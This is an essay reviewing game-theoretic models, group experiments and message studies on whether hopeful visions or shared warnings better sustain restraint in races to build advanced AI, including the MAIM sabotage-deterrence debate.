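An aim can serve as a focal point only if it specifies particular conduct. "AI for the benefit of all" is compatible with development at any speed, while a promise to train only what outside evaluators have cleared is much more restrictive. Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies here too, because even a firm that intends to race benefits when its rival goes slowly, and so has reason to promise restraint. A shared warning could serve as a focal point just as well as a shared vision, if it were equally public and precise.

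Fear of a disaster depends partly on hope for the future it would destroy. Suppose that racing would gain a party s, but would add a probability p of a disaster that destroys a future worth V to it. The party holds back if pV is greater than s, so doubling V has the same effect as doubling p. Persuading a government that a wonderful future is within reach therefore also gives it more to lose.

The equivalence is only partial because a better future often makes racing more attractive too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, multiplying all profits by ten changes nothing, since the gain from racing also grows tenfold. Raising α, the return on a firm's own progress, raises both cutoffs, so with a constant hazard it takes more danger to stop the race. Hope strengthens restraint only if it is for a future the party would enjoy without winning the race. A government that expects its rival to win and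 then dominate it has less to lose from disaster, and high enmity works this way in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Known and unknown thresholds

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms know exactly where safety ends. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) shows that such knowledge can matter a great deal. In Barrett's model, countries choose how far to cut their emissions. Each country's costs rise more steeply the more it cuts, and every cut brings a small benefit to all. If total cuts fall short of a threshold, every country suffers a catastrophic loss, X.

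In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must together cut 600 units, or 30 each, to avoid a catastrophe. Cutting q units costs a country q²/2, and each unit gives every country a benefit of 1. If a country cuts only 1 unit while the other 19 do their share, it saves 449.5 in costs, loses 29 in benefits and brings on the catastrophe. It will therefore do its share if X, its loss from the catastrophe, is at least 420.5. In Barrett's phrase, "nature herself enforces" the agreement. The game also has a bad equilibrium, in which every country cuts 1 unit because none can reach the threshold alone. This makes it a coordination game like the stag hunt, and a treaty can help countries settle on the better outcome.

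A treaty can also discourage countries from leaving. Suppose X is 500 and one country withdraws. The others can then cut less, so that the country that left has to cut 32.6 units to prevent the catastrophe, more than the 30 it owed as a member. It will make the larger cut because the catastrophe would cost it more.

Even when countries know the threshold for catastrophe, the feared loss, X, must be large to give each of them reason to help avoid it. The countries as a group gain from meeting the threshold once X exceeds 50. But when X is between 50 and 420.5, each does better by leaving the work to others, so they face a prisoner's dilemma.

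Uncertainty about the threshold makes this problem far worse. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 700, each country must cut 35 units to guarantee safety. A country that cuts one unit less saves about 34 and raises the chance of catastrophe by only half a percentage point. The group as a whole would want complete safety once X exceeded 113, but each country is tempted to cut less unless X is at least 6,800. At any loss between those figures, the countries can sincerely agree to aim for complete safety, yet each then has reason to cut less than its share.

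The figure of 6,800 follows from Barrett's formula for what a country does on its own, but Barrett's table gives 11,560. The difference is greatest when the uncertainty is small. For a threshold between 590 and 610, the table gives 8,703 and the formula gives 590, not far above the 420.5 needed when the threshold is known. The formula's answer fits better with later work by Barrett and Dannenberg, whose theory and laboratory tests found that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is below a certain level and fails above it.

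In Barrett's model, uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference to cooperation as long as the expected loss is large. This is awkward for people who campaign by warning of catastrophe, because vivid warnings may persuade governments that the loss would be enormous without showing them where the danger begins. Nobody can currently name the level of capability at which developers would lose control of an AI system, so AI appears to be on the side of Barrett and Dannenberg's line where cooperation fails.

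Rivals might get around this by agreeing on a substitute line, such as a limit on computing power. Crossing it would not cause a disaster, but the other side could respond, and the threat of a response is what sustains pacing at intermediate hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Barrett likewise advises climate negotiators to look for measures that don't depend on locating the threshold, and jokingly suggests building a Doomsday Machine that would set off a catastrophe at a stated concentration of greenhouse gases.

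### When rivals disagree about the danger

In these models, the parties have the same estimate of the danger. Suppose instead that, with the payoffs in the table above, firm A believes the hazard is 0.9 and firm B believes it is 0.4. A would gain by moving from racing to pacing, but B thinks racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.4, so B races. A expects this and races too, so the less worried firm determines the outcome.

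A could try to change B's mind, but B has reason to distrust A's warnings because it knows that A profits when B slows down. Evidence from a source that both trust would be more persuasive. A could also offer B a payment that stops if B races. B estimates that pacing costs it about 4 per cent of what pacing is worth, while A expects to gain three times that amount, so the payment could leave both better off. This benefit bargain suggests that offering benefits may be most useful when only one side is afraid.

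Rivals can also respond differently to the same estimate because one is ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, too, the firm that is behind races until it draws level. A frontrunner's proposal for an immediate freeze would require the laggard to stay behind.

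### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that doesn't fear the technology may still fear its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on this in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They reason that sole control of superintelligence could let one state dominate all the others, so the others will watch for any bid for it and try to sabotage the project. The sabotage might begin with covert interference and cyberattacks, and go on to physical strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less reason to seek sole control.

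The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens to stop a project before it is complete, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from developing nuclear weapons. The threat does not require the parties to agree that AI is dangerous in itself, so it avoids the problem of one rival being less worried about AI than the other.

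In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a party gets 5 by defecting on a cooperator and 3 by cooperating. If successful sabotage would leave the defector with 1, cooperating becomes the better choice once the chance of sabotage exceeds one half. But if the party values sole control at 100 instead of 5, the chance has to exceed 98 per cent. Deterrence is therefore much harder when a party believes the prize is huge.

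In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. It points out that developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and that even the successful Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state pursuing world dominance might accept a delay. Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state that halts its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a state has little to lose by continuing.

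The main objection is that states cannot tell when to act. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a red line, but MIRI argues that AI's contribution to research grows gradually, so there is no clear moment when the line is crossed. Even developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

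AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two mistakes that could follow. The United States might attack China for stockpiling chips that were meant for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a real breakthrough. American officials said they were surprised by R1, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 owed much to better algorithms and needed less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A state that expects its rival to attack by mistake has a reason to strike first.

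Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also deny that deterrence needs exact red lines. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it by taking down the power grid. But an attack that cuts off a country's electricity is conspicuous, while AI advances in many small steps, most of which look like ordinary business. A vague line on AI is therefore harder to respect and easier to cross gradually.

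Other proposals try to reduce the fear that would lead to an attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could signal that it would not use a decisive advantage against a rival's sovereignty. In its model, the signal is more than words because it affects what the leader would later gain by breaking its promise. A positive vision that included the rival's security could define what the leader promises, but something else would have to make the leader worse off for breaking that promise. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient. This conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals might see as a serious escalation.

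Sabotage also conflicts with the restraint that a shared danger can produce. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is easier to sustain when each side can quickly see what the other has built. Under MAIM, revealing where a state's most advanced project is running helps its rival check that the state is pacing, but also gives the rival a target for sabotage.

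## Experiments with groups

In the models described so far, rivals weigh gains and dangers correctly and act on the result. Experimenters can test whether real people do this.

### Thirst, a film and a stalled truck

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif used the term "superordinate goal" for an aim that two hostile groups both want but neither can reach alone. *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict* draws on summer camps he had run for American boys aged about 11 and 12. He picked healthy, well-adjusted boys from similar homes who had never met, so that old grudges or troubled childhoods could not explain any hostility.

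The best-known camp took place in 1954 at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma. Staff let two groups form separately, then set them against each other in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups, which called themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, traded insults, raided each other's cabins and soon wanted nothing to do with each other.

*Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1954) describes how the staff next arranged seven occasions for the groups to meet, including meals, a film show and Fourth of July firecrackers. The boys sat apart, jeered and threw mashed potato. Staff then secretly shut off the camp's drinking water, stuffed sacking into the tap on the storage tank and asked for about 25 volunteers to find the fault. The groups searched different stretches of the pipe, met at the tank and took turns trying to clear the tap. They got on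 well while they worked, but by supper they were throwing food at each other again.

The relationship changed only after several more joint tasks. Each group put in $3.50 to rent the film *Treasure Island*, which the camp said it could not afford alone. On a camping trip, the truck meant to fetch lunch appeared to break down, and the boys pulled it with the rope from their tournament tug-of-war. On the way home, the Rattlers spent a $5 prize on malted milks for all 20 boys. Staff asked the boys about each other after the tournament and again at the end of camp.

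| | Rattlers' views of Eagles, before and after | Eagles' views of Rattlers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Share of friendship choices that went to the other group | 6% → 36% | 8% → 23% |
| Share of "most disliked" choices that went to the other group | 75% → 15% | 95% → 47% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% → 5% | 77% → 23% |

The shared goals at Robbers Cave included a treat (a film) and a threat (a water shortage), though people often cite the experiment as evidence for shared positive goals. Staff had told the boys that vandals sometimes tampered with the water supply. In all the tasks, each group needed the other. In terms of the earlier models, staff replaced a contest that one side could win with a game in which neither could succeed alone. A government that expects to build advanced AI by itself still sees a contest it can win, however attractive the common aim.

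The camp experiment is evidence that joint projects reduce hostility more than friendly contact does. It is weaker evidence that the projects alone ended the hostility, because the tournament was over by then and there was no comparison group that was only given time to calm down. The food fights stopped after the cook appealed to the campers' self-interest, warning that she could not make such good meals if she had to keep cleaning up.

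### Why Sherif rejected a common enemy

At his 1949 camp, Sherif united hostile groups by giving them a common opponent. He left this method out in 1954 because he thought that uniting some groups against others leads to "larger and more devastating conflicts in the long run". His objection applies only when the common enemy is another group of people. It would apply to an alliance of democracies against China's AI programme, but not to two countries that unite against a disease or an accident.

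Economists and biologists have studied the common-enemy effect more formally. In *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments* (2016), Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer modelled two players facing danger together and found that more danger can either encourage or discourage cooperation. When both players are cooperating, one who stops loses more in a harsher environment. But if neither is cooperating, the harsher environment can also increase the losses of a player who starts alone, since a lone defender may suffer and still fail. Danger therefore tends to reinforce whatever the players are already doing, much as in a stag hunt.

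### The boys who would not fight

Sherif had also tried the experiment in 1953, at a camp in New York State, and abandoned it. *Dirty mirror or focal lens* (Perry, 2016) reconstructs that attempt from staff notes and interviews. The account is partly literary journalism, with some imagined scenes, but the main events come from the notes and from Herbert Kelman, a staff psychologist who kept his papers for 60 years.

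This time the boys had made friends as one large group before staff divided them into Panthers and Pythons. Staff promised knives to the winning team and rigged the contests to favor first one team and then the other. When Sherif cut the rope of the Panthers' flag, the Panthers blamed the Pythons. The Pythons swore on a Bible that they were innocent, and the Panthers believed them. After the Panthers won the tournament, they shook hands with the Pythons and suggested giving them a prize too.

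That evening another researcher, Marvin Sussman, wrecked the Panthers' tent. The Panthers ran to the Pythons' tent and threw the bedding about, but when the Pythons saw the damage to the Panthers' tent, they offered to help repair it. The boys then began questioning the adults, and one asked whether this was an experimental camp. Sherif called off the study.

Competition for a prize was not enough to make these boys enemies. Their earlier friendships probably helped them get along, as did the chance to accuse each other directly and hear the answer. They also came to share a grievance against the staff, so an unplanned common enemy may have helped unite them. Kelman told Perry that "these kids found their own way to reconciliation" and that Sherif should have studied how, instead of treating the camp as a failure.

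The staff controlled more of the 1954 experiment at Robbers Cave. Perry (2014) reports in *The view from the boys* that Sherif's colleague O. J. Harvey chose athletic boys because he expected them to compete harder, and that staff inflated scores to increase the rivalry. Harvey admitted to Perry that they let the Eagles win because they feared that homesick Eagles would leave if they lost. The boys' attitudes did change, but while adults controlled the food, the water and the score. The experiment also had only one pair of groups, so it cannot show how often such methods work.

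### The same choice in different words

Games played for money allow a cleaner test of language, because the experimenter can change the description without changing any payoff. In *Warm-Glow versus Cold-Prickle*, Andreoni (1995) did this with a public-goods game, in which each player divided tokens between a private account and a common one. Each token earned its owner one cent in the private account, or half a cent for each of the group's five members in the common account. Contributing a token therefore left the giver half a cent worse off but earned the group two and a half cents in total.

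One version of the instructions described contributing a token as a benefit to the other players, while the other described keeping a token as a harm to them. Any given combination of choices paid the same under both versions. Players contributed about a third of their tokens under the first version and about a sixth under the second.

This is good evidence that wording can change how much people cooperate when their interests stay the same. It is only indirect evidence for shared visions, because both versions were about what a player does to other people and neither mentioned a common future or a common disaster.

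The effect also depends on the players. In a follow-up, *Warm-Glow vs. Cold-Prickle*, Park (2000) sorted players by how much they valued other people's gains. The wording made the most difference to those who cared mainly about their own gains, and no significant difference to the cooperative players. The direction of the effect also varies between experiments. In 1986 Marilynn Brewer and Roderick Kramer found that people left more in a shared pool when taking from it than they contributed when paying into one. Taking and giving are harder to compare than Andreoni's two sets of instructions, but the result is a reason not to assume that positive wording generally works better.

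### Paying to avert a disaster

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) tested the effect of fear directly, in a game meant to resemble climate change. Students played in groups of six, and each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could pay nothing, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they all risked losing it, with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, which the experimenters had announced at the start. The table compares what a player could expect to keep if everyone paid a fair share of €20 and if nobody paid.

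| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Expected money if all paid €20 | Expected money if nobody paid | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | None of 10 |

People paid more when the danger was greater, as self-interest would suggest. But half the groups failed even when success was worth five times as much to each player as doing nothing. The players all knew the target, the deadline and the odds, but could not rely on each other to pay enough.

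Barrett and Dannenberg then tested the effect of an uncertain target. In their 2012 experiment, groups of ten had to contribute enough tokens to prevent a loss. Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding. When the threshold was known to be 150 tokens, groups nearly always avoided the loss, and making the size of the loss uncertain had little effect. When the threshold could be between 100 and 200 tokens, cooperation collapsed. Players pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. In the 2014 tests mentioned earlier, Barrett and Dannenberg restored cooperation by narrowing the range.

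These announcements are the nearest thing in the experiments to a declared common aim. They seem to have helped when each player did best by meeting the target if the others did. They did not sustain cooperation once each player could gain by giving a little less. Both results fit game theory, which predicts that non-binding announcements can help players coordinate in a stag hunt but won't secure cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

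### An AI race for two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play rival technology companies. Of the 471 they recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. In each round, each member of a pair chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in that round whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that had a 20 per cent chance of ending each time. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who were level split the prize.

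Only the winner, or both players if they tied, risked losing all their points from the race. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version. It was half that for a player who chose Unsafe half the time.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting data that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in both versions. The researchers also found no sign that people who liked gambling chose Unsafe more often.

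The payoffs suggest one reason why. The table gives the expected points for one player in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if both always play safe than if both always race. But a player can beat a rival who always plays safe by making a single unsafe move. Because the risk grows with the share of unsafe moves, that move adds at most ten percentage points. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent barely reduces the temptation to make it. Likewise, a warning about the worst case may do little to restrain a developer who plans to skip only one precaution.

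People did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 per cent. However, Fernández Domingos and Han added that version after seeing the first results, and 69 per cent of its players were South African, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the others. The difference was also no longer statistically significant once they controlled for players' characteristics and excluded the first round. The result only slightly favours the view that people respond to risk over the view that they ignore it altogether.

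The opponent's last move predicted behaviour better. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. That analysis was exploratory, and the planned one, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs, found a smaller and less certain effect. The finding about falling behind is less certain still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind tended to switch to Unsafe more often, but the result was significant only in some versions of the analysis. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose it again.

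If people do copy an opponent's unsafe moves, reassurance about what the rival is doing should help more than another warning about the danger. That would support Fudenberg and Koh's emphasis on making each side's progress visible. But the experiment did not test reassurance. The players could not talk, and nobody offered them a common aim.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe least often, 17 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite most often, 83 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54 per cent of the time, close to the human average of 56 per cent.

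People and models could have similar averages but play differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The opponent's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. The best predictor was the stated level of risk for two of the Gemini models and the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

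Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Its choices also changed with the story around the game, even when the rules stayed the same. It never chose Unsafe when the story was about technology, but did so up to a third of the time in other stories. A model that loses track of the race is not weighing a vision against a danger, so its sensitivity to wording is weak evidence of how a capable AI negotiator would behave.

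### Strangers, small stakes and a guaranteed prize

None of these experiments compared groups given a shared vision with groups given a shared threat while keeping the payoffs the same. Even a perfect comparison would leave out much of what makes cooperation between governments hard.

Players in the money games risk only small sums, represent no one but themselves, and are usually strangers who will never deal with each other again. A president who accepts limits on AI needs the support of a legislature, an army and an electorate, any of which may see the deal as surrender. Sherif recognised this problem and chose not to rely on talks between the boys' leaders, because a leader too far out of step "will cease to be followed". At Robbers Cave, Mason, who led the Eagles during the tournament and wanted to keep the groups apart, lost influence as the other Eagles grew friendly with the Rattlers.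 A leader who moves towards a rival too early could lose followers in the same way.

The experimenter also guarantees that the groups will benefit from cooperating. The truck at Robbers Cave worked all along, and the staff made sure that it started when the boys pulled. Stephen Worchel and colleagues found in 1977 that groups with a history of competition liked each other less after a joint task that failed. Governments that build an AI laboratory together would have no experimenter to ensure that it succeeded or that the benefits were shared as promised.

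## Studies of hopeful and fearful messages

Psychologists have also tested hope and fear by giving individuals a message and then measuring what they believe, intend or do. Most of these volunteers have no money at stake and no partner, unlike the players in Andreoni's study. But the method is close to what campaigners do when they describe a good or bad future and ask for support. Most of the experiments compare a hopeful message with no message, or a frightening message with a milder one. Few compare hope with fear directly, so a larger effect in one group of studies does not show that its motive is stronger.

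### Imagining a better society

People who picture an ideal society become more willing to work for change. In *Functions of Utopia*, Fernando, Burden and colleagues (2018) asked some of 201 Americans to describe their own utopia and gave the rest no such task. They then measured how willing people were to volunteer, donate or talk to friends to change society. The utopia writers averaged 4.76 out of 7 and the control group 4.34. This difference of 0.34 standard deviations puts the average utopia writer above about 63 per cent of the control group. The utopia writers were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined to call it fair.

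This is decent evidence that imagining a better world makes people want to act, but weak evidence that it brings rivals together. Each volunteer described their own utopia, and the researchers were not interested in what it contained, so a libertarian and a socialist could both have left the experiment more eager to campaign against each other.

People's support for a change seems to depend on how they imagine the society it would produce. In *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013), 595 people in eight studies imagined society in 2050 after a particular change, such as success against climate change, legal marijuana or more power for a religious group. They rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, technology, and people's values and character. Only the expectation that people would be warmer and more moral was consistently associated with support for the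 change in the present. Material progress was not a consistent predictor, yet visions of AI focus mostly on cures, cheap energy and wealth.

A later survey was more encouraging for advocates of material progress. Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world*, asked 6,196 people in 24 countries what else would improve if the world dealt with climate change. People who expected economic and scientific advances, or a more caring community, were more likely to act. These expectations predicted action about as well as the belief that climate change is important, whether or not people held that belief. A hopeful aim might therefore attract people who don't share the fear. However, both findings are correlations, and people who already favour a policy tend to expect good things from it.

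Experiments on climate change avoid that problem. *Visioning Sustainable Futures* (2024) reports that people who read about a low-carbon society in 2050 found such a society easier to imagine, thought green behaviour would do more to bring it about, and intended to behave more greenly themselves. The review *Collective future thinking and contemporary climate action* adds the condition that people must find such a future appealing for it to motivate them. A vision that attracts one rival and repels another would not meet that condition.

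### When a pleasant fantasy replaces effort

People who enjoy imagining a future may do less to reach it. Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, asked 164 female students to imagine wearing a beautiful pair of high-heeled shoes. About half then imagined how good they looked and how much everyone admired them, while the others questioned whether the shoes would be so wonderful. Systolic blood pressure, which the researchers used as a sign of readiness for effort, fell by about 1.7 millimetres of mercury in the first group and hardly changed in the second. The effect was small, accounting for about 2 per cent of the variation between people.

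In three further experiments, idealised fantasies left people with less energy than negative or neutral ones, and drained more energy when they concerned a more pressing need. This is a problem for hopeful writing about AI, which usually promises relief from pressing needs such as illness and poverty. Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2019), in *From Feeling Good to Doing Good*, conclude that indulging in such fantasies makes people feel accomplished but lowers their effort and success. But this research is about personal wishes, and people may react differently when they think about society as citizens.

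Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which a person imagines a wish fulfilled and then thinks about what stands in the way. Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues (2005), in *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals*, found that this makes people's commitment depend closely on how much they expect to succeed, so it helps most with goals they think they can reach. It also works with a feared future, which people contrast with the good things about the present.

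Fernando and colleagues asked 197 Americans to apply the method to their society. People who described their utopia and then their actual society became more willing to act than the control groups, but those who described them in the opposite order did not. Describing a utopia alone worked as well as contrasting it with reality, which was not the case for personal fantasies. The researchers suspect that anyone who imagines an ideal society compares it with the real one unprompted. The results may also differ because Fernando and colleagues asked only about intentions, whereas Kappes and Oettingen looked for signs of energy.

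### Warnings and remedies

There is much more evidence on fear. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 248 samples with 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by an average of 0.29 standard deviations more than milder messages or none. The researchers found no circumstances in which fear backfired. Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed the comparison.

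A frightening message has a larger effect when it also gives people a reason to believe in the remedy. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, pooled 158 comparisons to find out which kind of reassurance matters. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Reassurance in the frightening message | Effect with it | Effect without it | Source |
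|---|---|---|---|
| That the remedy works, that the reader can carry it out, or both | 0.43 | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| That the remedy works | 0.35 | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| That the reader can carry it out | 0.29 | 0.31 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

Telling people they were capable of acting made no difference, but telling them the action would remove the danger did. If this carries over to AI, a warning should win more support for an agreement when people believe the agreement would work. Someone who expects the other side to cheat has no reason to believe it will work, so good verification might help persuade voters as well as governments.

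Some health researchers think that fear does nothing without reassurance that people can avert the threat. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, accepted only studies that varied both the threat and the reassurance and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, the threat changed behaviour only when people had strong grounds to believe they could avert it. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes an emerging consensus against fear appeals for similar reasons. In the larger analyses, however, frightening messages had some effect even without reassurance, though many of the included studies measured only attitudes or intentions.

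Evidence on behaviour is weak across the whole field. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) covers 54 articles, only one of which measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus made no difference. Most fear research also concerns dangers that people can escape by themselves, for example by giving up smoking. AI policy is more like environmental and social topics, where one person's action achieves little. On those topics, Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06, while Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24.

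### A gloomy message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports the best test of messages on a worldwide danger, a tournament with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. Each participant did one of 11 short exercises about climate change or, in the control group, read a literary passage. They then gave their views on climate change and climate policy, and chose whether to share on social media a fact about eating less meat. Finally, they could do the tedious task of searching up to eight pages of numbers for a particular pattern. The researchers paid to have a tree planted for each page completed.

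A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change increased sharing by 12.1 per cent, more than any other exercise. But its readers planted fewer trees than the control group, and among people with low to moderate belief in climate change it reduced support for climate policies. Policy support rose most, by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, among people who wrote a letter for a child to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. Writing the letter also reduced tree planting.

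The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so people may have planted fewer trees because they ran out of time or patience, not because gloom discouraged them. When the researchers adjusted for length, some exercises still reduced tree planting, while five others now appeared to increase it.

None of the 11 exercises simply described a good future, so the tournament did not compare hopeful messages with fearful ones. The exercise closest to a call for cooperation appealed to people to join others in working together. It reduced tree planting, and among the firmest sceptics it cut willingness to share the fact by up to 12 per cent.

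Experts are poor judges of which messages will work. In a linked study, neither academics nor members of the public could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), which reports on another tournament, found that telling people their carbon footprint, a practice major environmental bodies promote, did not change their behaviour. These results are a reason to be cautious about confident advice on how to talk about AI.

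### Does loss aversion favour fear?

Forum essayists who call for more hopeful writing about AI have to address loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In 1992, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated that people weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains of the same size, which seems to favour warnings. The essayists reply that this estimate comes from small gambles with known odds, whereas the stakes in AI are vast and uncertain. They add that research on health messages favours hopeful ones.

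The point about small gambles is fair, but it counts against the health studies too. Taking up exercise is a personal decision with fairly familiar consequences, so it is also very different from agreeing to a treaty on superintelligence.

In the health studies, hopeful messages had only a small advantage. Gallagher and Updegraff (2012), in *Health Message Framing Effects on Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, compared messages about the benefits of acting with messages about the costs of not acting. The hopeful version was better at encouraging preventive behaviour such as exercise, by the equivalent of about 0.17 standard deviations. It had no advantage in changing attitudes or intentions, which most public messages about AI try to change. Both versions were about the reader's own health, so neither described a future that a whole society might want.

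Loss aversion does not reliably predict which messages will work. Some psychologists had inferred from it that frightening messages would work especially well for tests that might bring bad news, such as cancer screening. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no significant difference between how well frightening messages worked for such tests and for prevention.

The same theory predicts that people will gamble to avoid a loss, which is more worrying for rivals. By Tversky and Kahneman's formula, ignoring their separate adjustment for how people treat probabilities, an even chance of losing 100 feels about as bad as losing 45 for certain. Someone facing a certain loss of 50 would therefore rather take the even chance of losing 100. A government that believes it is losing its lead in AI might likewise prefer a dangerous race to a safe decline. A warning that everyone could lose control of AI and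 a warning that China is about to win both appeal to fear, but the first is a reason to cooperate and the second is a reason to race.

Hopeful messages can also draw on loss aversion. People judge losses against what they expect to have, so if they expected AI to cure their parents' dementia, anything that put the cure at risk would feel like a loss. That could make them more careful with the technology, or more impatient with anyone who wanted to slow it down.

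### Messages about AI

Many people are already both excited and concerned about AI. In a spring 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 42 per cent of adults were equally concerned and excited, 34 per cent were more concerned than excited, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

Few experiments directly compare hopeful and fearful messages about AI. One in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019) comes close. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told Americans that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some people then read an argument for staying ahead, some a warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war, and some a similar warning with a plea from Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all. On average, people weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should cooperate with China, even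 if cooperating meant giving up some of its advantage. The messages did little to change these preferences.

This is the most relevant result for shared visions, and it is discouraging for both camps. But Zhang and Dafoe ran the survey in 2018, when few people had used a capable AI system. Hawking's plea also came with a warning about war, so the experiment could not separate the effect of hope from that of fear. Perhaps most usefully, the survey found that many people saw no conflict between racing and cooperating. When a poll reports majority support for an AI agreement, that majority may include people who would stop supporting it once they learned what their own country had to give up.

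In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published a larger set of experiments, *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. They showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain headlines about AI's potential catastrophes, present harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. But they did not test whether this worry would make anyone accept a treaty that required sacrifices, or whether a picture of a shared future would be more persuasive.

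### From citizens to governments

A change in public attitudes can affect what a government does, at least in a democracy. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, asked members of Israel's parliament to consider an imaginary crisis and varied what the politicians were told about public opinion. The politicians were more willing to use force when they believed that the public favoured it, and they expected that defying voters would seriously damage them politically. The same pressure could make a leader sign an AI agreement or refuse one.

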